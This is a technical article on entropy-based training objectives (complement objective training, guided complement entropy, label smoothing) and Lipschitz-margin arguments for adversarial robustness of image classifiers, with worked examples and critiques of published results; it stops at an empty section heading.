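# Entropy-based training objectives and local Lipschitz bounds in adversarial robustness

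## Classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the argument in outline

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier's prediction stays the same when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the input. Neural-network image classifiers have little of it by default, and a change too faint for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. One proposed remedy is an entropy-based training objective, which alters the loss function, the quantity that training minimises, so that the network learns to give the right class a high probability and to spread the remainder evenly over the wrong classes. The hope is that errors are harder to induce when no wrong class is much more probable than the others.

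The usual justification for that hope comes from elementary analysis. If a classifier favors the right class by a large margin, and that margin can shrink only slowly as the input moves, the input has to move a long way before the label changes. A local Lipschitz constant quantifies this kind of limit as the largest rate at which a function's output changes per unit of input change, within a stated ball around an input.

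### Scores and probabilities

A classifier for K classes computes K raw scores from an input x and predicts the class with the highest one. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The resulting probabilities are positive, sum to one and rank the classes in the same order as the logits. They depend only on the differences between logits, since zᵢ − zⱼ = ln(pᵢ/pⱼ), so adding the same number to every logit does not change them.

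Most experiments in this field use two small image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing). Suppose a network assigns the logits in the second column below to a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse. A second network gives "horse" the same probability but divides the rest equally among the other nine classes.

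| Class | Logit, first network | Probability | Logit, second network | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (true class) | 5 | 0.811 | 5 | 0.811 |
| Deer | 3 | 0.110 | 1.34 | 0.021 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.040 | 1.34 | 0.021 |
| Each of the other seven | 0 | 0.005 | 1.34 | 0.021 |

Training compares the probabilities with a one-hot label, a list of ten numbers with a 1 for horse and 0 everywhere else. The standard loss is cross-entropy, −Σ yᵢ ln pᵢ, where y is the one-hot label. The zeros remove every term except −ln p for the true class. Both networks therefore have the same loss, −ln 0.811 ≈ 0.209, although the first gives one incorrect class a clearly higher probability than the others and the second does not. *Complement Objective Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) starts from this insensitivity to the incorrect classes, whose probabilities cross-entropy lowers only indirectly,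 because all the probabilities sum to one.

That is true of the loss value, but it slightly understates what cross-entropy does. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) rewrote the same loss in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* as ln(1 + Σ exp(zₖ − z_true)), where the sum is over the incorrect classes. This form shows that a lower loss means larger gaps between the true logit and the others. The slope of the loss with respect to an incorrect logit equals that class's probability, so in the first network, training pushes down the logit for deer (0.110) about twenty times as hard as the logit for ship (0.005). Ordinary training therefore already pushes hardest against the most probable incorrect class, but it assigns the same loss to any two outputs that give the true class the same probability.

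Entropy supplies such a preference. The entropy of a set of probabilities, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures how evenly they are spread. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable, with a maximum of ln 10 ≈ 2.30 for ten classes. The first network's output has an entropy of 0.74 and the second's 0.90. Raising the entropy of the whole output would also pull probability away from horse, so Chen and colleagues defined complement entropy, which applies the formula only to the incorrect classes after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.

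### Adversarial perturbations and the robust radius

An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an input x such that the classifier labels x correctly and x + δ incorrectly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first described such perturbations for deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label, and for every network and every image they studied, they found one that was hard to see. This contradicted the earlier assumption that a network which recognises an image will also recognise anything almost identical to it. Random noise does far less damage. Accuracy on MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, was still 51% after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made the digits hardly readable. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06, computed against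 a particular classifier, reduced that classifier's accuracy to zero.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such faint changes matter: there are thousands of them, and each one reduces the lead of one class over another. Suppose that this lead is w·x, a sum of n pixel values with weights w, and that an attacker may change each value by at most ε. The most damaging attack changes every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, and reduces the lead by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the lead shrinks by about 3.1, which is more than the first network's lead of 2 for horse over deer.

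A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A norm ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x in that norm. On CIFAR-10, an L-infinity ball of radius 0.04 allows each of the 3,072 values to shift by about ten of its 255 brightness steps, and the corners of that ball are about 2.2 from its centre in the L2 norm. A radius quoted without its norm is therefore close to meaningless. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* but acknowledged that neither captures human perception exactly.

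The stable region of an input is the set of inputs around it on which the predicted class does not change. It can be very irregular, extending far in some directions and barely at all in others. The robust radius is the radius, in a stated norm, of the largest ball around the input that lies inside the stable region. It equals the distance at which the label first changes, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) call the "minimum adversarial distortion" in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Because this radius depends only on the direction in which the boundary is closest, a training method can enlarge the stable region in nearly every direction without changing the robust radius, if the nearest boundary does not move.

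Computing the robust radius exactly means finding the nearest input with a different label, a search over thousands of dimensions with many local optima. Hein and Andriushchenko describe this problem as typically intractable, so researchers work with bounds instead. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.5 gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the robust radius. A proof that no perturbation smaller than 0.1 changes the label gives a lower bound of 0.1, called a certified radius. A failed attack gives no bound, and the standard example of why it doesn't establish robustness is defensive distillation, which retrains a network on another network's softened probabilities. This method had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded on every image they tried. The earlier attacks had been too weak to reveal that the distilled networks were fragile.

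The same caution applies to robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and perturbation size. Because an attack can miss perturbations that would cause an error, robust accuracy can overstate, but never understate, the share of inputs that would be classified correctly under every perturbation of that size. Most defences nonetheless rest on this kind of evidence. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, observes that mitigations tend to be adopted because they appear to work in practice, without a proof of security.

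### The standard attacks

The five attacks that recur in the experiments on entropy-based objectives are all white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its gradients. This assumption favours the attacker, and NIST makes it to test a system against the worst case. An adaptive attack also exploits knowledge of the particular defence.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the weighted-sum argument. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, in one step. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the step many times at a smaller size, with a fresh gradient each time, and clips the result back into the L-infinity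 ball. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used a version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that does much the same from random starting points inside the ball.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the momentum iterative method (MIM), which follows a running total of past gradients, with older ones counting for less. This helps the search escape poor local maxima of the loss. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest successful perturbation instead of searching within a fixed ball. It minimises the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a difference of logits (the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the wrong class the attacker wants), and it searches for the constant that yields the smallest successful perturbation.

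The extra steps make attacks much more successful. When Dong and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection, FGSM succeeded on 72.3% of images, while the iterative attacks, with or without momentum, succeeded on all of them. But more steps help only if the gradients are informative. A network with misleading gradients can look robust even though adversarial examples remain nearby. This is called gradient masking.

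### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical by giving equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM-perturbed ones. On MNIST, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.25, their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues put the idea into a general form, as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

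min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ denotes the network's weights, L the loss, S the set of allowed perturbations (usually an L-infinity ball), and E the average over images x with labels y. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. The trainer solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights using the perturbed images instead of the originals.

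If the inner maximum were computed exactly, a sufficiently small loss on an image would guarantee that no allowed perturbation of that image could fool the network. PGD finds a high point of the loss, but not necessarily the highest. When Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence that gradient-based search would not find perturbations with a much higher loss, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist. Their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried.

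Each PGD step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps per batch takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. A loss function that made networks robust without an attack in the training loop would therefore be very attractive.

### The argument for flattening

The argument that entropy-based objectives are such loss functions is spread across several papers. Chen and colleagues conjectured that, once the incorrect classes share the leftover probability evenly, none of them is likely to have enough to "challenge" the true class. They offered this mainly as a reason to expect better accuracy on new images, and expected robustness to follow. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, made robustness the main aim and promised "adversarial defense for free". Their stated reason is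 that the objective widens the gap between the true class and the incorrect ones, and they cite Weng and colleagues on why a wide gap helps. The theorem they rely on, which Hein and Andriushchenko had proved in an earlier form, requires both a large gap and a small limit on how fast that gap can change near the input. An entropy term directly addresses the size of the gap but contains no term for its rate of change.

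This gap is the logit margin, the true class's logit minus that of the runner-up, the highest-scoring incorrect class. For the horse photograph, it is 2 in the first network and 3.66 in the second. The argument needs four premises, which together support the conclusion that training raises a lower bound on the robust radius. This is slightly weaker than concluding that training raises the radius itself, since the radius can stay the same or even shrink towards the bound as the bound rises.

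1. **Training flattens the incorrect-class probabilities.** It moves a network from outputs like the first in the table towards outputs like the second.

2. **Flattening enlarges the logit margin.** If the true class keeps its probability, this is arithmetic: an even split gives the runner-up the smallest share it can have. If the true class loses probability along the way, the margin may not grow.

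3. **The margin divided by the local Lipschitz constant bounds the robust radius from below.** Suppose that the margin can change by at most 4 per unit of L2 distance, everywhere within distance 1 of the horse photograph. Then a margin of 2 guarantees a radius of at least 0.5, and a margin of 3.66 guarantees about 0.91.

4. **Training does not raise that constant enough to cancel the gain, on test inputs as well as training inputs.** In the example, a rise in the constant from 4 to 7.3 would bring the guaranteed radius back to 0.5. Such a rise is easy to produce: doubling every logit doubles the margin and the constant together, and leaves every predicted label in the input space exactly as it was.

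## Complement entropy and guided complement entropy

The first premise of the argument for flattening is that training evens out the probabilities of the incorrect classes. Two methods from the same research group are designed to do this directly. Complement objective training (COT) adds a flattening step to ordinary cross-entropy training, and guided complement entropy (GCE) replaces cross-entropy. Both measure flatness by complement entropy.

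### Definition and range

Let p be the probability of the true class. The incorrect classes divide the remaining 1 − p among themselves, and class j has the share qⱼ = pⱼ/(1 − p). This is the probability of class j on the assumption that the true class is not the answer. Complement entropy is the entropy of the K − 1 shares:

C = −Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ

C is zero when a single incorrect class holds all the remaining probability. Its maximum is ln(K − 1), reached only when all the shares are equal, which gives each incorrect class a probability of (1 − p)/(K − 1). This maximum follows from writing C as the average of ln(1/qⱼ), weighted by the shares qⱼ. The average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average, and the weighted average of 1/qⱼ is K − 1.

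In the horse photograph's first output, with logits of 3 for deer, 2 for dog and 0 for the other seven classes, the shares are 0.583, 0.214 and 0.029 each. Complement entropy is then

C = 0.583 × 0.540 + 0.214 × 1.540 + 7 × 0.029 × 3.540 ≈ 1.36

In the second, flat output, each of the nine incorrect classes has a share of one ninth, so C = ln 9 ≈ 2.20, the highest value possible with ten classes. The peaked output's C is 62% of that maximum.

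The entropy of the whole output splits into two parts, one for the division between the true class and the rest, and one for the division among the rest:

total entropy = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + (1 − p) C

For the peaked output this is 0.48 + 0.19 × 1.36 ≈ 0.74, and for the flat one 0.48 + 0.19 × 2.20 ≈ 0.90. Because C is multiplied by 1 − p, how evenly probability is spread over the incorrect classes hardly affects total entropy once the network is confident. Complement entropy drops that factor and the terms that would pull p down. It also sets no target for p, unlike label smoothing, which sets one and splits the remaining target probability evenly among the incorrect classes.

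### The true class's logit drops out

Substituting the softmax formula into qⱼ cancels the logit of the true class. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Hierarchical Complement Objective*, write the shares in this form, as a softmax over the incorrect logits alone:

qⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zₖ), with the sum over the incorrect classes

Complement entropy therefore depends only on the differences among the incorrect logits. If the horse's logit in the first network fell from 5 to 1, the network would classify the photograph as a deer and give "horse" a probability of 0.07, but C would still be 1.36. The logit form also avoids a division by zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the true logit exceeds the others by about 17, which makes the denominator of pⱼ/(1 − p) zero.

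With only two classes, the single incorrect class always has a share of 1, so C and its gradient are always zero. The maximum of C, ln(K − 1), is also zero, so any loss that divides by it, as GCE does, is undefined. A spam filter or tumour detector with a yes-or-no output therefore cannot use either method without first splitting one of its labels into several.

### A gradient that does not fade with confidence

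Differentiating C with respect to an incorrect logit gives

∂C/∂zⱼ = −qⱼ (ln qⱼ + C)

Training maximises C by minimising −C. A gradient step lowers the logit of every incorrect class whose share is above exp(−C) and raises the logit of every incorrect class whose share is below it. The table compares the derivatives of −C with those of cross-entropy for the first network's output, both as it is and with the horse's logit raised so that p is 0.999. A positive entry means training lowers the logit.

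| Class | Share q | Derivative of −C, at any p | Cross-entropy, p = 0.811 | Cross-entropy, p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse (true class) | none | 0 | −0.189 | −0.001 |
| Deer | 0.583 | 0.480 | 0.110 | 0.0006 |
| Dog | 0.214 | −0.038 | 0.040 | 0.0002 |
| Each of the other seven | 0.029 | −0.063 | 0.005 | 0.00003 |

Cross-entropy's derivative for an incorrect class is that class's probability, (1 − p)qⱼ, so it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident. The derivative of −C doesn't depend on p and shrinks only as the shares become equal, so a photograph the network already classifies with near certainty still contributes fully to flattening them.

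The entries in the complement column sum to zero (up to rounding), so a step lowers the deer logit by as much as it raises the other eight combined. The dog logit also rises slightly, although dog's share is already above one ninth, because the threshold exp(−C) is 0.256 at this point. As deer's share falls, the threshold drops towards one ninth and the dog logit starts to fall as well.

Flattening also raises p as a side effect. The classes whose logits fall have larger exponentials than the classes whose logits rise, so the sum of the incorrect exponentials shrinks. A full step of size 1 on the logits in the table raises p from 0.811 to 0.843 without changing the horse's logit. This gives some support to the statement in *Imbalanced Image Classification with Complement Cross Entropy* (Kim, Lee and Jeon, 2020) that a network becomes more confident in the correct class as it neutralises the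 others. But real training changes weights that all classes and images share, so a change that flattens the output for one photograph can lower the true class's probability on another.

### Alternating updates

Chen and colleagues built COT around two updates for each batch of training images:

1. Run the batch through the network, compute the cross-entropy averaged over the batch, and update the weights to lower it.
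2. Run the batch through the updated network, compute the complement entropy averaged over the batch, and update the weights to raise it.

The extra forward and backward pass made training about 1.6 times as long in their experiments, a much smaller increase than the roughly elevenfold one from adversarial training with ten attack steps.

Complement entropy and cross-entropy can have quite different scales, so Complement Objective Training (COT) divides complement entropy by K − 1. It uses this scaling in all its experiments, and the scaling worked well enough that the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, did not need retuning. The justification is empirical, and the division makes the flattening term very weak when there are many classes. Its largest possible value is 0.244 for ten classes (ln 9 / 9) and 0.007 for a thousand. On the horse photograph, the division reduces the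 term's derivative for deer from 0.480 to 0.053, about half of cross-entropy's 0.110. If the shares stay the same, the term's derivative for the deer logit exceeds cross-entropy's when p passes about 0.91, and is roughly ninety times as large at p = 0.999. In COT, cross-entropy therefore has more influence on images that are hard for the network, and complement entropy has more on those it already gets right.

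Kim and colleagues, at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, combined the two terms into one loss, cross-entropy minus C/(K − 1), and updated the weights once per batch instead of alternating between them. Their version ran about 1.7 times as fast as the alternating one and was usually slightly more accurate in their tests.

### Accuracy on unperturbed images

Chen and colleagues tested COT on five standard convolutional networks, including the 110-layer ResNet-110. The table below gives the percentage of test images misclassified on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. The COT figures are means over five runs on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations, and over three runs on CIFAR-100.

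| Network | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, COT | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, COT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 7.56 | 6.99 ± 0.12 | 29.22 | 27.90 |
| PreAct ResNet-18 | 5.46 | 5.08 ± 0.14 | 25.44 | 24.73 |
| ResNeXt-29 | 5.20 | 4.69 ± 0.12 | 23.45 | 21.90 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 4.40 | 4.34 ± 0.03 | 21.91 | 20.99 |
| DenseNet-BC-121 | 4.72 | 4.67 ± 0.03 | 21.73 | 20.54 |

Error falls in all ten comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance alone, but the size of the effect is less certain. On CIFAR-10, COT reduces the number of mistakes per 10,000 images by 57 for ResNet-110 and by six for WideResNet-28-10. The 12.5% relative reduction that Chen, Wang and colleagues highlight for ResNeXt-29 compares the best of five COT runs (4.55% error) with the baseline. Using the mean of the five runs gives 9.8%. They report no spread for the cross-entropy results, so we can't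 tell how much of any gap comes from an unlucky baseline. In the notes to their released code, they describe the PreAct ResNet-18 figures as the best test errors over 200 training epochs. Selecting the best epoch on the test set makes both methods look better than they are, though not necessarily by the same amount.

A later paper on hierarchical objectives from the same group (Chen and colleagues) shows how much the baseline matters. It repeats several rows of the CIFAR-100 comparison, with identical results for PreAct ResNet-18, ResNeXt-29 and WideResNet-28-10. For ResNet-110, however, it reports 27.93% with cross-entropy and 27.24% with COT, so the benefit of COT falls from 1.32 percentage points to 0.69. The baseline changed by 1.29 points between the two papers, about as much as the improvement first reported.

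The gains are modest on larger image collections. Chen and colleagues lowered ResNet-50's error from 39.39% to 39.20% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 200 classes, and from 24.7% to 24.4% on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, where the cross-entropy figure came from the network's developers. The largest absolute gain came outside vision, on one-second recordings of spoken commands, where one network's error fell from 6.06% to 4.50%. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, COT added 0.2 to 0.3 points to scores of about 26 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Cross-entropy and COT performed almost equally in the hierarchical-objective experiments on semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of a picture. The average overlap between predicted and true regions was 49.70% with cross-entropy and 49.65% with COT on one network, and 51.05% and 51.07% on another.

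Kim and colleagues provide evidence from outside the group, mostly on datasets where some classes have far more training images than others. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which class sizes fell exponentially and the largest class had 100 times as many images as the smallest, accuracy was 68.80% with cross-entropy, 71.28% with COT and 71.98% with the combined loss. On CIFAR-100 with the same imbalance, the accuracies were 43.49%, 43.94% and 44.21%. Their most striking result, an 11-point rise on a small set of road-marking photographs, is probably due to a weak baseline. The rise was for ResNet-101, which reached only 88.16% with cross-entropy, although the shallower ResNet-50 reached 98.78% with the same loss.

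They also varied the weight on the flattening term, and large weights reduced accuracy. On ordinary, balanced CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.39% at a weight of 1, 94.81% at 10 and 91.96% at 50. The loss still divides C by K − 1 = 9, so a weight of 10 makes the coefficients on cross-entropy and raw complement entropy roughly equal. On the heavily imbalanced version, accuracy fell from 71.98% at a weight of 1 to 51.08% at 50. The comparison can't show whether a little flattening helps on the balanced data, because it has no cross-entropy baseline there and the smallest weight they tried was 1.

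One possible reason is that the incorrect classes are not equally wrong. In the hierarchical paper, Chen and colleagues call it "counter-intuitive" to push "cat" and "truck" towards the same probability for a photograph of a dog. Their alternative separately flattens the probabilities of two groups, the other classes in the true class's broad category and all the remaining classes, so that similar classes can keep a higher probability than dissimilar ones. CIFAR-100 has 20 broad categories of five classes each, so the groups contain 4 and 95 classes. This version had a lower error than COT on all seven networks tested on CIFAR-100 (26.46% against 27.24% for ResNet-110), and it lowered the error of ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 24.4% to 24.0%. Complete flatness therefore does not seem to be the best target, at least for accuracy. However, the hierarchical version gives up part of the original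 rationale, because it no longer pushes a similar class such as "cat" down to the level of the rest.

### The flat valley, and how guided complement entropy tilts it

COT needs cross-entropy because complement entropy alone cannot teach a network which class is correct. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with three classes, one true and two incorrect. Whenever the two incorrect probabilities are equal, C has its maximum value of ln 2, whatever the value of p. An output of 0.9 for the true class and 0.05 for each of the others therefore has the same loss as an output of 0.2 for the true class and 0.4 for each of the others, although the second is a misclassification. On a plot of the loss against the two incorrect probabilities, these outputs form a valley with a flat floor. Training moves the output into the valley, but the loss has no slope along the floor to move it towards p = 1.

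In COT, the cross-entropy updates supply that movement. COT also did better than cross-entropy against single-step attacks, but Chen and colleagues conjectured that the gradients of the two objectives compete and that this limits robustness to stronger attacks. The conjecture is wrong for the logits, because a small flattening step raises p and leaves the true logit unchanged, which also lowers cross-entropy. Any competition must therefore arise in the shared network parameters, and the accuracy that Kim and colleagues lost at high weights suggests that it does.

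GCE combines the two aims in one expression. It multiplies complement entropy by a guiding factor, p raised to a power α between 0 and 1, and divides by the largest value that complement entropy can take. For one image, the loss is

L = −p^α · C / ln(K − 1)

and training minimises its average over the batch. The division keeps the loss between −1 and 0 for any number of classes. It approaches −1 only when the incorrect classes are level and p is close to 1, so the floor of the valley now slopes towards the right answer.

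For the horse photograph with α = 1/3, the guiding factor is 0.811^(1/3) ≈ 0.933 in both networks. The first network has C / ln 9 ≈ 0.621 and a loss of −0.933 × 0.621 ≈ −0.58. The second has C / ln 9 = 1 and a loss of −0.93. GCE therefore gives the flat output a much lower loss, while cross-entropy gives both outputs the same loss.

The published formula has the opposite sign. Chen and colleagues print a minus sign in front of Σ qⱼ ln qⱼ, every term of which is zero or negative, so the printed expression runs from 0 to +1, but they describe its range as "between 0 and -1". The version published at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, has the same mismatch. Minimising the printed expression would defeat the purpose, because it is lowest when one incorrect class takes the whole remainder or when p is zero. Their plots show the intended version, in which the loss falls to its minimum as p approaches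 1 with the incorrect classes level. The error probably comes from their account of the minus sign in complement entropy. They describe it as the step that turns the entropy into a loss, but it is part of the definition of entropy and makes the value positive. Turning entropy into something to minimise takes a second minus sign, which the COT paper's algorithm includes.

### The exponent α

The exponent α controls how the loss falls along the valley as p rises. With α = 1 the loss falls steadily, while with a smaller α it drops steeply near p = 0 and then flattens out. As α approaches zero, the guiding factor disappears and the valley becomes flat again. Chen and colleagues argued from their three-class plots that α should be neither close to 1 nor very small. They judged the plots for α = 1 and α = 1/3 satisfactory, but not the one for α = 1/10, because its region of lowest loss includes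 outputs that misclassify the image.

The three outputs in this table show that the problem is already present at 1/3. The first two classify the image correctly and the third does not.

| True class and two incorrect classes | Cross-entropy | −C / ln 2 | GCE, α = 1 | GCE, α = 1/3 | GCE, α = 1/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.11 | −1 | −0.90 | −0.97 | −0.99 |
| 0.6, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.51 | −0.54 | −0.33 | −0.46 | −0.52 |
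| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.61 | −1 | −0.20 | −0.58 | −0.85 |

At α = 1/3, the wrong output with an even remainder has a lower loss than the correct output with an uneven one. GCE ranks the three outputs in the same order as cross-entropy only at α = 1. A different ranking does not necessarily harm training, because the gradient at the wrong output still points towards a higher p. But the average loss over a batch can fall along with accuracy if more even remainders on some images lower the loss by more than newly misclassified images raise it.

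The gradient on the true logit helps to explain how α affects learning. Complement entropy does not depend on that logit, and the derivative of p with respect to it is p(1 − p), so

∂L/∂z_true = −α p^α (1 − p) · C / ln(K − 1)

The corresponding derivative of cross-entropy is −(1 − p). When the incorrect classes are equally probable, GCE therefore raises the true logit with α p^α times the strength of cross-entropy. This factor goes to zero with p, so GCE raises the true logit only weakly on the images the network gets most wrong. Chen and colleagues intended this, reasoning that the optimiser should not update too strongly on an image while the network is still unsure of it. As p approaches 1, the factor 1 − p removes the pull on the true logit, but the flattening part of the gradient keeps its strength, so GCE is almost purely a flattening loss on images the network already classifies with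 confidence.

The effect on accuracy depends heavily on α. Chen and colleagues trained one standard network per dataset, a small one called LeNet-5 for the MNIST digits, ResNet-56 for both CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, and found these percentages of test images misclassified:

| Loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 7.99 | 31.90 | 39.54 |
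| GCE, α = 1/2 | 0.61 | 9.18 | 40.59 | 43.36 |
| GCE, α = 1/3 | 0.67 | 7.18 | 31.75 | 38.56 |
| GCE, α = 1/4 | 0.64 | 6.93 | 31.80 | 38.69 |
| GCE, α = 1/5 | 0.68 | 6.91 | 31.48 | 38.26 |

At α = 1/2, GCE's error on CIFAR-100 is 8.7 percentage points higher than cross-entropy's. At 1/3 and below, GCE matches or slightly beats cross-entropy on every dataset. The factor α p^α offers a partial explanation. An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 1/K. With ten classes, p starts near 0.1 and the factor is 0.16 for α = 1/2 and 0.13 for α = 1/5, so the larger exponent has a slight advantage. With a hundred classes, p starts near 0.01 and the order reverses, with 0.05 for α = 1/2 and 0.08 for α = 1/5. This fits the good result for α = 1/2 on MNIST and the poor ones on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It doesn't explain the rise to 9.18% on CIFAR-10, which may come from images whose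 true-class probability falls well below 0.1 during training.

On all three photograph datasets, the lowest error comes at the smallest α in the table. The best value may therefore be smaller still, and the warning against a very small α is based only on the three-class plots. The table gives one figure per cell with no measure of spread, and the improvement on CIFAR-100 is at most 0.42 points, which is small compared with the variation in the baseline. For the same network and dataset, the hierarchical-objective paper reports a cross-entropy error of 29.41%, about two points better than the best GCE result here. The CIFAR-100 results support at most the claim that GCE with a small enough α does not noticeably harm accuracy. The evidence for an improvement is stronger on CIFAR-10, where the error falls from 7.99% to 6.91%.

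GCE needs only one update per batch, so it avoids COT's extra computation, and it can also replace cross-entropy in adversarial training. Chen, Liang and colleagues set α to 1/3 in their experiments with attacks, and the example command in their released code uses 0.333. The clean errors for those experiments are therefore 0.67% on MNIST and 7.18% on CIFAR-10, rather than the lowest in each column.

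## Label smoothing, reverse cross-entropy and detection

COT and GCE even out the probabilities of the incorrect classes and put no limit on the true class's probability. Label smoothing, which is older and far more common, also rewards spread-out probabilities, as does an entropy bonus on the whole output. These objectives differ in which output has the lowest loss, and therefore in how large a logit margin training produces.

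### Label smoothing and whole-output entropy

With a one-hot label, cross-entropy keeps falling as the true logit rises further above the others, and it approaches zero only as the gap goes to infinity. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues introduced label smoothing in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) because they suspected that widening this gap without limit leads to overfitting and makes a network slow to adapt. They mixed the one-hot label with a uniform distribution over the K classes, giving the uniform part weight ε, so the target is 1 − ε + ε/K for the true class and ε/K for each of the others.

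The loss is still a cross-entropy, and its derivative with respect to any logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability. These derivatives are all zero only when the output equals the target. If the true class's target is t and the incorrect classes share the rest equally, the logit margin at the optimum is

margin = ln( t(K − 1) / (1 − t) )

With ten classes, a target of 0.9 for the correct class leaves 1/90 for each incorrect class, so the margin is ln 81 ≈ 4.39. The common setting ε = 0.1 gives a target of 0.91 and a margin of ln 91 ≈ 4.51. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the same ε gives a margin of about 9.1. Label smoothing lowered the ImageNet error of Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues' network from 23.1% to 22.8%.

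Beyond that margin, training lowers the true logit, which complement entropy never does. For the first horse output, where p is 0.811, a target of 0.9 lowers the deer logit (derivative 0.099) and raises the horse logit (−0.089), much as COT would. If the horse logit rises until p is 0.999, its derivative becomes +0.099 and the deer logit's becomes −0.011, so training lowers the horse logit and raises that of deer, its closest rival.

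Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, rewarded the entropy H of the whole output instead, which amounts to minimising −ln p − βH for some weight β. They tied this penalty to label smoothing through the direction of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL(a‖b) = Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ)

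KL(a‖b) generally differs from KL(b‖a). Up to constants, label smoothing adds a multiple of KL(u‖P), where u is the uniform distribution over the K classes and P is the network's output. This term grows without limit as any class's predicted probability approaches zero. The entropy bonus adds a multiple of KL(P‖u), which never exceeds ln K.

The entropy bonus also sets a finite margin. For any given p, H is highest when the incorrect classes are equally probable, so they are equally probable at the optimum. For such outputs, the derivative of the loss with respect to p is −1/p + βm, where m is the logit margin, and it is zero when m = 1/(βp). With ten classes and β = 0.25, this gives p ≈ 0.903 and a margin of about 4.43, almost the same values as label smoothing with a target of 0.9.

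| Loss, with ten classes | Classes it evens out | p at the optimum | Logit margin at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | none | 1 | unlimited |
| Cross-entropy with an entropy bonus, β = 0.25 | all ten | 0.903 | 4.43 |
| Label smoothing, target 0.9 | all ten, towards a fixed target | 0.9 | 4.39 |
| COT and GCE | the nine incorrect ones | 1 | unlimited |

Label smoothing therefore conflicts with the second premise of the argument for flattening, which is that flattening enlarges the margin. A network that would have reached a margin of 10 under cross-entropy has a smaller one under label smoothing, though this doesn't necessarily make it less robust. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) studies linear classifiers with two classes and proves that on Gaussian data every convex logit penalty leads to the same direction for the weight vector,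 whatever the penalty's strength. Only the vector's length changes. Distance to a linear boundary depends only on the direction, so in this setting a stronger penalty shrinks the margin without moving the boundary. For deep networks the evidence comes from attacks, and *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses it to conclude that label smoothing brings no real robustness.

### Reverse cross-entropy

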